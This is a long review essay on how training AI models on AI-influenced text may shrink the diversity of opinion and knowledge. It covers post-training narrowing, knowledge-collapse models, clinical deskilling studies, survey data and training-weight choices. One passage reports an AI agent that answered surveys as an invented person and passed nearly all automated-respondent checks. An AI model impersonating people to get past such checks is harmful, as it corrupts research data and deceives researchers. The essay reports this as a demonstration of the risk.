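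The researchers tested three model families on data from sources they had not used in training. The table shows the mismatch between the models' answers and people's, where 0 is a perfect match. For comparison, a model that always gave the majority answer to a question that split people 60/40 would score 0.16 or 0.24, depending on the base of the logarithm used in the measure.

| Test and model | Pretrained | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
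|---|---|---|---|
| Global opinion surveys, Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Global opinion surveys, Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Global opinion surveys, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Political deliberation, Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Political deliberation, Qwen3 14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Political deliberation, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

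Across seven datasets, ordinary post-training made models match the target distribution of answers less closely in 20 of 21 comparisons with the pretrained model. Spectrum Tuning, a different post-training method, did better than the pretrained model in 10 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The loss of range is therefore avoidable, at least in fairly small models that choose from a list of answers.

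Models trained this way generally do worse on standard ability tests than models with ordinary post-training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for chatting and for representing a range of opinion. If chatbots have already shaped the opinions of the people surveyed, a model that matches those opinions will also reproduce the chatbots' influence.

#### Asking for several answers

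After post-training, a model can still describe some of the range of opinion that its answers no longer show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even spread over several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. Such a model might correctly describe a 60/40 split in opinion and still give every user the majority view.

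*Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several responses, such as five, with their probabilities. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with an ordinary request, and it recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. The probabilities may not cause this gain, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o and found that a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of them, compared with 77.6% for the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt.

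Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they tested switching off the model's written reasoning, not asking it for several answers. Asking for several views would help someone exploring a question. It would help less if they wanted a single post to publish, because they would still choose one version, perhaps the most typical.

### Narrowing on purpose

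Developers also narrow a model's answers deliberately, to remove abuse, falsehoods and mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate the diversity lost by removing wrong answers from the diversity lost among correct ones. In instruction following, 83% of the loss was among correct answers. In one programming test, less than 10% was, and the rest came from removing errors. The RL-Zero versions kept most of their diversity but solved only 50–61% of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

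Narrowing can favor a false answer over the true one. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models tested on it had converged on those misconceptions, so taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than using a single answer.

Matching human opinion on every question would be a mistake. If one person in ten believed that vaccines contain microchips, a model that matched opinion perfectly would give that answer to one user in ten. A developer therefore has to decide which questions call for a range of views and which call for a correct answer. Many public arguments contain both kinds. The debate over nuclear power, for example, includes a factual question about how many people have died in accidents and a value judgment about how much risk a country should accept for cleaner electricity.

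## Can offline communities and independent experts supply the anchor?

Experts who work without AI and communities that live mostly offline can tell a developer what people think about new questions that texts from before chatbots don't cover. But neither source is sure to stay independent of AI, because experts have the same reasons as anyone else to ask a chatbot, and people who have never used one still talk to people who have.

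The theorems about accumulating data assume that the amount of human data in each generation doesn't depend on how people behave. In practice, people write about things they have found out or thought through, and a good chatbot gives them less reason to find things out or think them through themselves.

### How many people still find things out?

Le turns this choice into a simple model. Suppose people need to know facts, such as which bus goes to the hospital, and 5% of the facts change between one AI model and the next. A correct answer has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one has a payoff of 0. Each person can find out for themselves, which always gives the correct answer but subtracts c from their payoff, or ask the AI, which subtracts nothing but is sometimes wrong. Everyone then writes down what they believe, and the next AI learns from it.

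If c = 0.3, finding out earns 0.7. As long as the AI is right more than 70% of the time, asking pays better, so more people ask. Their writing repeats the AI's answers, including some that are no longer true, and the next AI is less accurate. If accuracy falls below 70%, people go back to finding out, and their reports improve the next AI. The process settles where both choices pay the same:

accuracy of the AI = 1 − c

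The AI ends up right 70% of the time, however well its developer designs it. People earn 0.7 on average, the same as they would without the AI. Le takes this result from the anthropologist Alan Rogers, who described it in 1988 for people who copy one another.

Someone must keep finding out, or accuracy would fall below 70%. If a share u of facts changes each generation and the AI copies facts faithfully, the share of the training text that must come from people who found out for themselves is

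fresh share = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

With u = 0.05 and c = 0.3, this is 0.035 / 0.285, or 12.3%. If AI models write 30% of the text directly, people write the other 70%, so 17.5% of people must find out for themselves.

Imperfect copying raises the share of fresh text needed. If the AI loses a tenth of the facts each time it copies them, Le's general formula puts that share at 18.9% when no facts change and 28.9% when 5% of them do. An AI that always states the majority answer also needs more fresh text, because a new fact must appear more often than the old one before the AI will state it. In Le's simulation, this raised the required share from 12% to 32%. Post-training tends to push models towards the most common answer, so the higher figure may be more realistic.

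#### When finding out is easier for some people

A pharmacist can look up a dose in seconds, while a patient might need an hour. In Le's example with unequal costs, c varies evenly from 0 to 0.6 and AI models again write 30% of the text. People with c below 0.19 find out for themselves, and everyone else asks the AI. The AI is right 81% of the time, and the average payoff rises to 0.84. All of the gain goes to people who ask, while those who find out for themselves earn the same as before.

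This is good for accuracy, but it also means the people who still supply independent text are not a random sample. If retired engineers find it easiest to form a view on nuclear power, they will write much of the independent text about it.

#### Checking the AI's answers

People can also ask the AI, check its answer and find out for themselves only if it is wrong. If checking lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, accuracy and average payoff both settle at 0.93 in Le's model. This outcome is stable because when more people check, the AI becomes more accurate and checking becomes less worthwhile, so some people stop. If too few check, accuracy falls and checking becomes worthwhile again. With c = 0.3, checking has this effect as long as it lowers the payoff by less than 0.21.

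The table compares the outcomes when AI models write 30% of the text. The last column follows from Le's formulas.

| Situation | Accuracy of the AI | Average payoff | People who find out or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.70 | 100% |
| Asking or finding out, equal costs | 0.70 | 0.70 | 17.5% |
| Asking or finding out, unequal costs | 0.81 | 0.84 | 32% |
| Asking or checking, equal costs | 0.93 | 0.93 | 98% |

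The high payoff from checking therefore depends on nearly everyone doing it. If AI models wrote none of the text, 68% would be enough.

It is uncertain whether people would check that often. In Le's model, each person has less reason to check when others do. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) instead assumes that people have more reason to check when others do, so a population that rarely checks could stay that way. Le confirmed the model's results with simulated agents that follow its rules, but nobody has tested them with real users.

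### When AI makes some knowledge cheaper

The model in Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) is closer to the question of diversity than Le's, because it tracks whether rare knowledge survives rather than whether answers are right. It represents knowledge as a bell-like curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI's sample from the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more if their own sample brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable as others neglect it.

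This incentive isn't enough to preserve the tails. Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper and 0.40 if they are half the price.

The size of the effect depends on some strong assumptions. In these runs, the AI returns only content within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes more than two fifths of the distribution. With a cut-off at two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. The loss keeps growing only if each new generation assumes that what the public currently knows is all there is to know. Without this turnover, the tails get thinner and then stabilize. The loss is also smaller when people quickly notice the value of rare knowledge.

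#### Advice that removes the reason to learn

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) attributes the loss to people learning less. Good decisions require general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares, as when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution, but they get almost no reward for that contribution. An AI that gives good advice on the particular case removes most of their reason to study it, so the shared knowledge stops growing.

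Shared knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is its precision (1 / variance), then

1 / next X = 1 / (X + what people add) + drift

With a drift of 0.05 and people adding 10 in every period, X stays at 10. If AI halves that amount and people keep adding 5, X falls only to 7.8. It can fall much further if people respond to the loss. General knowledge makes their effort worthwhile, so they make less effort when there is less of it, which reduces general knowledge further.

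Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this spiral can end in a trap with no general knowledge if a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%. In that case, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and if the AI's advice is accurate enough, every society does. If effort is less sensitive to its reward, better advice still reduces general knowledge but doesn't create the trap. In both cases, making the AI more accurate eventually leaves people worse off, while better sharing of what people learn always helps.

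Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, points out that nobody has measured this sensitivity, although the result depends on it. Kallel also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension of the model, and find that the trap remains but some knowledge survives in it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for assuming that generations do not overlap. In reality, experts who trained before chatbots may teach for another 30 years, which should at least delay a collapse.

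### Questions without a correct answer

Le, Peterson, and Acemoglu and colleagues all assume a truth that people can get closer to or further from. In Le's model, that truth also brings people back to finding things out for themselves, because relying on a wrong answer has consequences, such as missing a bus. But someone who adopts a chatbot's view on whether the death penalty is ever just may never encounter a reason to regret it.

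If people accept any well-argued view as good enough, asking the AI always earns 1 and forming one's own view earns 1 − c, so everyone with a positive c asks. Only people who enjoy thinking about the question, or feel they ought to, still work out a view for themselves. There are many such people, since millions argue about politics unpaid. But their number depends on how much they mind expressing a view that isn't quite their own, and a fall in accuracy won't increase it. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment didn't seem to mind much, since they usually preferred the AI's exaggerated version of their opinion.

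Checking is also less useful for opinions. Le counts everything a checker writes as fresh. That is reasonable for facts, because the bus timetable is the same whoever confirms it. But people can only check an opinion against their own values and judgement, and reading the chatbot's answer may already have influenced both. An opinion they accept after reading and considering it isn't independent, even if it is sincere.

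Facts and opinions also differ in who has to supply them. One passenger can find out the new timetable for a whole city, but can't supply everyone else's opinion of the bus company. The 12.3% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much independent opinion a model needs. That depends on whether every group with a distinct view still supplies some of it.

### Do experts keep their skill?

An expert who uses AI every day might lose the ability to judge without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

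In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

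Doctors may have come to rely on the markings and searched less carefully without them. But the study had no comparison group, so the season, a different mix of patients or an existing trend could also explain part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

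A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which Norway's quality registry uses as a stand-in for adenomas.

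| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five found them more often and two stayed about the same.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill.

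The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

Other studies are more encouraging but no more decisive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although doctors' skills can change in that time for many reasons. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that those who trained with AI did better in later examinations than those who trained without it.

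#### Skill and independent judgement

Together, these results suggest that experts can use AI regularly without permanently losing a visual skill. They provide less evidence about whether the experts' opinions remain independent. A doctor may spot polyps as well as ever and still get their view on who should be screened, or at what age, from a chatbot. To measure this, researchers would need to compare the opinions of doctors who use chatbots with those of similar doctors who don't, on questions where good doctors disagree.

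Experts who avoid AI may also add less variety than one would expect from their number. The lowest correlation between experts' forecasts that Broomell and Budescu report is 0.82, and even at that level, 100 experts are equivalent to only 1.2 statistically independent ones. Experts can anchor a model's answers to factual questions, but they are a poor substitute for the public on questions of value.

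### Questions people no longer ask in public

Independent judgement reaches a training set only if someone publishes it. Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site where AI developers could collect the replies. Many now ask a chatbot instead. Acemoglu and colleagues cite this as evidence that AI already discourages people from adding to shared knowledge.

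*Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. It compares the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. These comparisons make a general decline in online forums an unlikely explanation, but something that affected only English-speaking programmers, such as layoffs at technology companies, is harder to rule out.

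Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines in posting among experienced and inexperienced users, and no significant change in the quality of posts as other users rated them. This suggests that the decline was not limited to questions others had already answered, whose loss would matter little. A separate study from the same year, by Burtch, Lee and Chen, found that newer users were the most likely to leave.

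Burtch and colleagues also looked at programming communities on Reddit and found no evidence of a decline. They suggest that social ties protected these communities, since people go to Reddit for company as well as answers. This is hopeful for opinion, because people usually argue about politics or religion with someone in particular, and a chatbot is less of a substitute for that. But even if people keep posting, their posts may no longer be independent.

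Wikipedia seems to fall between the two. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues, who found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT was a good substitute. An average for the whole site would therefore understate the loss in those subjects.

The decline of Stack Overflow did not make AI models worse at programming, although Le's model might suggest it would. One likely reason is that developers can run a program to see whether it works, so they don't depend entirely on people to correct the models. They have no such test for opinions.

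### Recording people who write little

The International Telecommunication Union estimates that more than two billion people still don't use the internet. Many others use it but rarely write anything public. A model can learn these people's views only if someone records them and the developer gives the recordings some weight.

Without such recordings, large communities can be almost absent from a model's output. Peterson prompted two small, now old models, Phi-2 and Llama 2, to list 20 languages, 100 times each. Italian, which has about 68 million speakers, appeared 508 times. About 72 million people use sign languages, but the only one listed was German Sign Language, which appeared once.

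Face-to-face surveys are the best-established way to record the views of people like these. Afrobarometer, a research network, interviews 1,200 or 2,400 adults per country across much of Africa, usually in a language the respondent chooses. Its interviewers visit randomly selected households, so the sample doesn't depend on who likes to write online.

The results are still tiny compared with pretraining data. If 1,200 people each spoke 1,000 words, the transcripts would contain about 1.6 million tokens, about one ten-millionth of the text used for Llama 3. Developers would have to repeat them many times in pretraining or use them in post-training, as Sorensen and colleagues did with survey answers.

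Even a careful interview can misrepresent people. In *Who's Asking?*, Adida, Ferree, Posner and Robinson compared Afrobarometer answers from 14 countries and found that people answered differently when the interviewer came from their own ethnic group. The differences were largest between groups with a history of political conflict. A model trained on these answers would learn what people were willing to tell a particular interviewer. Translation and transcription can introduce further errors, especially if an AI model does the work and polishes what people said.

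#### Who gives permission?

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can record its own speech and keep control of the recordings. In 2018, it asked people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours in ten days, and Te Hiku Media used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software. It refused to give them to technology companies and wrote a licence that allows only uses that benefit Māori.

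This did not keep the language out of other companies' models. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system whose training data included more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the internet. Te Hiku Media publicly questioned what right OpenAI had to use it.

The volunteers read out prepared sentences, so the recordings preserve how people speak but not what they think. Most of the volunteers probably spoke English and used the internet. The case provides little evidence about independent opinion, but it is good evidence that a community can collect speech quickly when it trusts the collector, and that consent given to one organisation doesn't bind another.

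Opinions are more sensitive than pronunciation. In a village of 300 people, a transcript by "a midwife who opposes the mine" identifies its author even without a name. Removing mentions of her job and the mine would protect her but also remove what made her view distinctive. If she later withdraws, a developer can delete the transcript from the archive but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model. Her neighbours may also object, since the model may treat her view as the village's.

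For these reasons, agreeing to an interview shouldn't count as agreeing to AI training. A community that controls its own recordings could decide for itself whether to allow training, and might prefer a locally trained model to a share in a global one. But if the people who refuse hold different views from those who agree, respecting their refusal leaves those views out of the data, and giving the other interviews more weight can't replace them.

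Independent opinion from one place also can't replace missing opinion from another. A farmer in Malawi who has never seen a chatbot can say what she thinks of fertiliser subsidies or her government, but her answers can't restore the range of Dutch opinion on nuclear power. The communities least influenced by AI often take little part in the debates where its influence is strongest.

### How AI reaches people who don't use it

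A person can be offline and still get a chatbot's opinions second-hand. Suppose a tenth of a village has fully adopted a chatbot's view, which is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest have never used the chatbot, and each has an innate opinion of 0.5, a stubbornness of 0.3, and gives everyone equal attention. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the non-users' opinion settles at 0.557. The average opinion moved by the same amount in the earlier example, where an AI edited everyone's posts by a tenth. An interviewer who spoke only to non-users would record 0.557 as the independent view.

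To look for this kind of spread in speech, Yakura and colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks on YouTube and podcast conversations (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*). They found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release.

Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot wrote. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), Anderson, Galpin and Juzek reduced this problem by using 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. They report a moderate increase in the use of words associated with AI but no consistent change for similar words that AI doesn't favour. Some of the AI-associated words may already have been becoming more popular, in which case the models and the speakers were following the same trend.

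Neither study shows that people who avoid chatbots picked up these words from people who use them, because the researchers didn't know which speakers used chatbots. Academics and technology podcasters are also among the people most likely to use them. A speaker can start saying "delve" without changing any opinion, and neither study measured whether opinions spread along with the words. The studies make indirect influence plausible, but they don't measure how far it reaches into offline communities.

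#### AI answers in surveys

Online surveys are much cheaper than visits to people's homes, but participants may not write the answers themselves. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed users of a popular online platform for research participants. About 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. This figure is self-reported and counts people who had ever done so, not the share of answers that a model wrote.

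The researchers also compared answers that people had written before ChatGPT with answers from language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when describing social groups. As an extreme example, suppose 34% of survey participants let a model answer for them, and the model always gives the majority view. A view that 40% of people hold would then appear in only 26% of the answers.

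Some survey respondents may not be people. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person, and it passed 99.8% of the checks researchers use to catch inattentive or automated respondents. His experiment shows that this fraud is possible but did not measure how often it happens.

Interviewing people at home largely prevents both problems, since the interviewer can see who is answering and whether they are consulting a phone. Home interviews still don't show how people formed their opinions. Interviewers could ask how often people use chatbots and where they heard their arguments, although few people can trace an opinion to its source.

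Researchers could also compare places where hardly anyone uses AI with places where many people do. But such places tend to differ in age, income and education too. If a developer gave more weight to answers from places with little AI use, the model's range of opinion might widen because those answers contain less AI influence, or because older and poorer people have different views. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need interviews with the same people before and after chatbots reached them.

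## Which design choices keep independent sources weighted?

A developer who has found some independent text still has to decide how heavily to weight it, how often to update the model, whether everyone should use the same model and what to keep from earlier rounds. In mathematical models, these choices can matter more than the amount of independent text. Even an AI that weights every group by its share of the population can leave people with a less accurate belief than they would have without AI.

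### An AI that averages the people who consult it

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, describe a population trying to learn one number, such as how many points an AI tutor adds to a pupil's test score. (Acemoglu also co-wrote the model in which AI advice removes people's reason to learn, but this one is separate.) Each person starts with an independent and equally reliable estimate. No new evidence arrives after that, so people can only talk to one another and consult the AI. In every round,

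new belief = (1 − β) × average of the beliefs the person hears + β × the AI's latest output

new AI output = ρ × the AI's latest output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

Here β measures how much a person relies on the AI, and ρ is the share of the AI's output that carries over from one round to the next, so a low ρ means the AI updates quickly. In the second equation, each group's weight is its training weight, which may differ from its share of the population because some groups write more than others.

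Everyone eventually holds the same belief, a weighted average of the starting estimates. Because those estimates are equally reliable, the final belief is most accurate when each has equal weight. If a majority group is three times as large as a minority group, for example, it should have 75% of the weight. Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far the result is from that ideal.

Even without AI, the majority gets too much weight if people mostly talk to their own group. Let h be how many times likelier a link is within a group than between groups. The majority's weight is 75% at h = 1, 88% at h = 10 and close to 90% when the groups hardly mix. The majority has three times as many members as the minority, and when the groups hardly mix, each of those members also has about three times as many contacts, so the majority has about nine times as much influence.

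### How much weight should the majority get?

If both groups rely on the AI equally, the majority's weight in the final belief lies between its weight without AI and its training weight. The AI therefore helps if its training weights move that final weight closer to 75%.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when a majority is π times as large as the minority, the AI always makes learning worse if the majority's training weight exceeds π² / (π² + 1). For π = 3, this threshold is 0.9. The threshold is also the most weight the majority could have without AI, at any level of segregation, so an AI trained above it always gives the majority even more weight. More segregation then increases the error.

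Whether a training weight between 0.75 and 0.9 helps or does harm depends on the society. For example, a weight of 0.85 does harm at h = 2, where the majority would have had 81% without AI, but helps at h = 10, where the majority would have had 88%.

Suppose the developer tries to correct the balance by over-weighting the minority, giving it 60% of the training weight although it is only a quarter of the population. The table follows from the paper's formulas with β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5.

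| Segregation (h) | Majority's weight without AI | Majority's weight with AI | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 72% | Worse |
| 10 | 88% | 78% | Better |
| 100 | 90% | 58% | Worse |

When the groups mix freely, there is no imbalance to correct, so the extra weight creates one. When they are moderately segregated, the extra weight offsets the majority's dominance. When the groups hardly talk to each other, the AI becomes the main link between them, and the final belief moves towards the AI's 40/60 split. Conversation between the groups is too rare to counteract the developer's choice. A developer who wants to correct for under-representation would therefore have to know how segregated the society is.

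### Why fast updating makes every weighting risky

Training weights that match the population are a safe choice if both groups use the AI equally, but one group may use it far more. The next example keeps the majority's training weight at 0.75, with h = 60 and ρ = 0.5. Anyone who uses the AI has a β of 0.5.

| Who uses the AI | Majority's weight in the final belief |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% |
| Everyone | 76% |
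| Almost only the minority | 98% |
| Almost only the majority | 40% |

If only the minority uses the AI, its members replace much of what they hear from their own community with output that mostly reflects the majority, while the majority hears almost nothing from them. If only the majority uses it, the AI exposes them to the minority's views, but the minority hears little from the majority. In both cases, the error is larger than it would be without AI.

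No single training weight lets the AI help in every case. If the majority ignores the AI, the majority's training weight must be below 0.13 for the AI to help. If the majority relies on the AI almost completely and the minority ignores it, that weight must be above 0.91.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when ρ is above a threshold, some range of training weights improves learning across every pattern of reliance and every level of segregation they consider, and that no range does when ρ is below it. They also prove that the threshold is at least 0.5. In a society with a three-to-one majority and segregation of up to about 60, it is roughly 0.98, so the AI can move only about 2% of the way towards current beliefs in each round.

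Slow updating works because the AI's first output comes directly from the independent starting estimates, before conversation within groups distorts them. An AI with a high ρ keeps most of that first output for a long time, so it preserves much of the original data.

The theorem sets a very demanding standard, since the AI must help whether a group ignores it or relies on it for almost everything. A developer with good usage figures could instead choose a weighting that suits the actual society. The model also gives no basis for recommending a retraining schedule, because a round is one exchange of beliefs and nobody has worked out how many rounds pass between releases of real AI models. Slow updating has no downside in this model because the truth never changes, but a real AI model that hardly updated would keep giving outdated answers.

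### One model for everything, or one for each topic

A single set of training weights also causes a problem if different groups know about different things. For example, people on the coast may know about fish stocks, while people inland know about soil. Acemoglu and colleagues compare one global AI, which uses the same weights for both topics, with two local ones. Each local AI learns only from the community that knows its topic, and that community relies on it more than the other community does.

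Ideally, the people who know a topic would have all the weight on it. The table shows an example where h = 10, ρ = 0.5, and the coast has three times as many people as the other community. Everyone relies on the global AI at β = 0.2. With local AIs, people rely on their own community's AI at β = 0.3 and on the other community's AI at β = 0.1.

| | Coast's weight on fish | Inland's weight on soil |
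|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88% | 12% |
| One global AI | 81% | 19% |
| Two local AIs | 95% | 54% |

With one global AI, the two percentages always add up to 100, so improving one topic worsens the other. The paper proves that local AIs do better than no AI on both topics, and that replacing them with a global AI makes at least one topic worse. This holds even if the AIs update quickly.

Part of this result comes directly from the assumptions that the developer knows who is informed about what, and that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero that counts as much as anyone else's. Real communities may overestimate what they know. The argument works best for local facts, and less well for questions such as whether the death penalty is just, where no community is better informed than the others.

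All these figures measure the accuracy of one shared belief, not how many views remain. People in this model have no innate opinion to return to, so everyone eventually agrees, with or without AI. A minority with 42% of the weight moves the consensus further than one with 10%, but in the end nobody holds the minority's original view. The theorems are therefore a poor guide to diversity, although they show that a group's training weight can differ greatly from its eventual influence.

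### Keeping previous data is not the same as keeping original data

Slow updating helps in that model because the AI starts from good information. It doesn't help in Bos and Bosi's model, where the AI may already be wrong.

They suppose that each new AI learns from a share γ of "initial/previous data" and a share 1 − γ of current social content. The choice between "initial" and "previous" turns out to be crucial. Let e be the average distortion in what people believe, meaning its distance from the truth, and q the distortion in the AI's output. With no filtering, the averages follow

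next e = m × e + b × q

next q = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

Here m is the part of people's distortion that survives a round of talking and checking, including any amplification as people repeat it. b is the part of the AI's distortion that reaches people and survives their checks. In the second equation, γ multiplies the AI's latest distortion, which includes the mistakes of all earlier rounds, so the retained data is previous data rather than original data.

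To find the tipping point, suppose that neither distortion changes from one round to the next. The second equation then gives q = e for any γ below 1. Substituting this into the first gives e = (m + b) × e, so

m + b = 1

Distortion fades if m + b is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, whatever the retained share γ. This agrees with the boundary that Bos and Bosi state, b = 1 − m. Retaining more previous data only slows the growth or the fading. With m = 0.6 and b = 0.5, distortion doubles about every 14 rounds if γ = 0.5 and every 36 rounds if γ = 0.9. With m = 0.5 and b = 0.3, it halves in about 6 rounds if γ = 0.5 and 19 if γ = 0.9.

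If γ is instead the share of original, undistorted data, the second equation becomes next q = (1 − γ) × e, because that data adds no distortion. The tipping point is then m + (1 − γ)b = 1. With m = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the loop becomes stable once original data makes up more than 20% of the training data, whereas no share of previous data below 100% would stabilize it.

#### How much filtering would be enough?

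Bos and Bosi also let a regulator remove a share κ of the AI's distortion before it reaches people. This reduces b to (1 − κ)b, so the minimum filter is

κ = 1 − (1 − m) / b

In the example, that is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 20%. Removing a fifth of the AI's errors therefore improves stability as much as reserving a fifth of training for original data.

A society that would be stable without AI needs no filter under the paper's own equations, yet the paper concludes that such a society needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI. Without filtering, m + b is an average of the rate at which distortion survives among people and the rate at which distortion from the AI survives. The second rate is below 1 because people always catch some of the AI's errors. The first is also below 1 if the society would be stable without AI, so m + b is below 1 and the society stays stable.

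A filter is needed only if people amplify distortion faster than they correct it. In that case, the filter can be weaker as AI use rises. Suppose people catch 10% of distortions and amplify the rest by a factor of 1.2. The filter must remove 69% of the AI's distortion if people get a tenth of their information from AI, about 10% if they get three tenths, and none if they get half. The required strength falls because, in these equations, people amplify what they hear from each other but not what they hear from the AI. This result does not justify using more AI, because the equations leave out the distortion that a slanted AI adds in every round.

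### Which human data helps most?

In both of those models, human data varies in how close it is to the truth. Diversity also depends on whose data the developer uses. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who use an AI for tasks with no single right answer, such as writing in their own style. Each person has a preference on a scale, and explaining it to the AI takes effort. Most preferences are near the average.

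People with common preferences accept the AI's default output because it is close enough to what they want. People with unusual preferences tell the AI more about what they want, and those with the most unusual preferences may do the work without AI. People in between end up with the output furthest from what they wanted, because the default fits them badly, but not badly enough for them to make much effort to correct it.

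The outputs then become the starting point for the next AI, and variety shrinks each round. In a simulation, Castro and colleagues replaced part of the AI's training distribution each round with human data from a chosen part of the population. Preferences had a variance of 1, and everyone had to use the AI.

| Human data in each round | Variance of outputs in the long run | Outputs identical to the default |
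|---|---|---|
| 1%, from the most unusual people | 0.57 | about 60% |
| 50%, from the people nearest the average | 0.05 | about 80% |

Fifty times as much human data preserved less than a tenth of the variance. Data from typical people mostly repeats what the AI already produces, while data from the extremes replaces what the loop removes.

The choice of measure explains part of this contrast, because variance gives the most weight to extremes. On a bell curve, the most unusual 1% of people contribute about 0.08 to the population's variance of 1, while the middle half contributes only 0.07. When the 1% came from the extremes, three in five outputs were still identical to the default, so variance can be high even when many outputs are the same. The simulation also provides little information about moderately unusual people, who lose the most.

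Training on whatever is furthest from the average would be a risky way to apply this result. On the open web, that includes spam, hoaxes and jokes as well as sincere minority opinion. The model has only one dimension, but real views can be unusual in many ways, and the developer would have to decide which ones count. The simulation supports the more modest rule that a developer should not spend the whole budget for human data on typical people.

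This seems to conflict with the warning by Acemoglu and colleagues about over-weighting a minority, but the extra weight has a different effect in their model, where it changes what everyone believes. Castro and colleagues keep preferences fixed, so the extra weight only makes it easier for people to get the output they wanted. In a real opinion loop, over-weighting unusual views could have both effects.

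Castro and colleagues also prove that variety never falls to zero if enough people would rather do the task themselves than accept the default. In their simulations, variety rises and falls in cycles. As the AI becomes blander, the most unusual users leave and write for themselves. Their writing makes the next AI more varied, and these users return. This protection weakens if people lose the ability to work alone.

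### Does it help to have several models?

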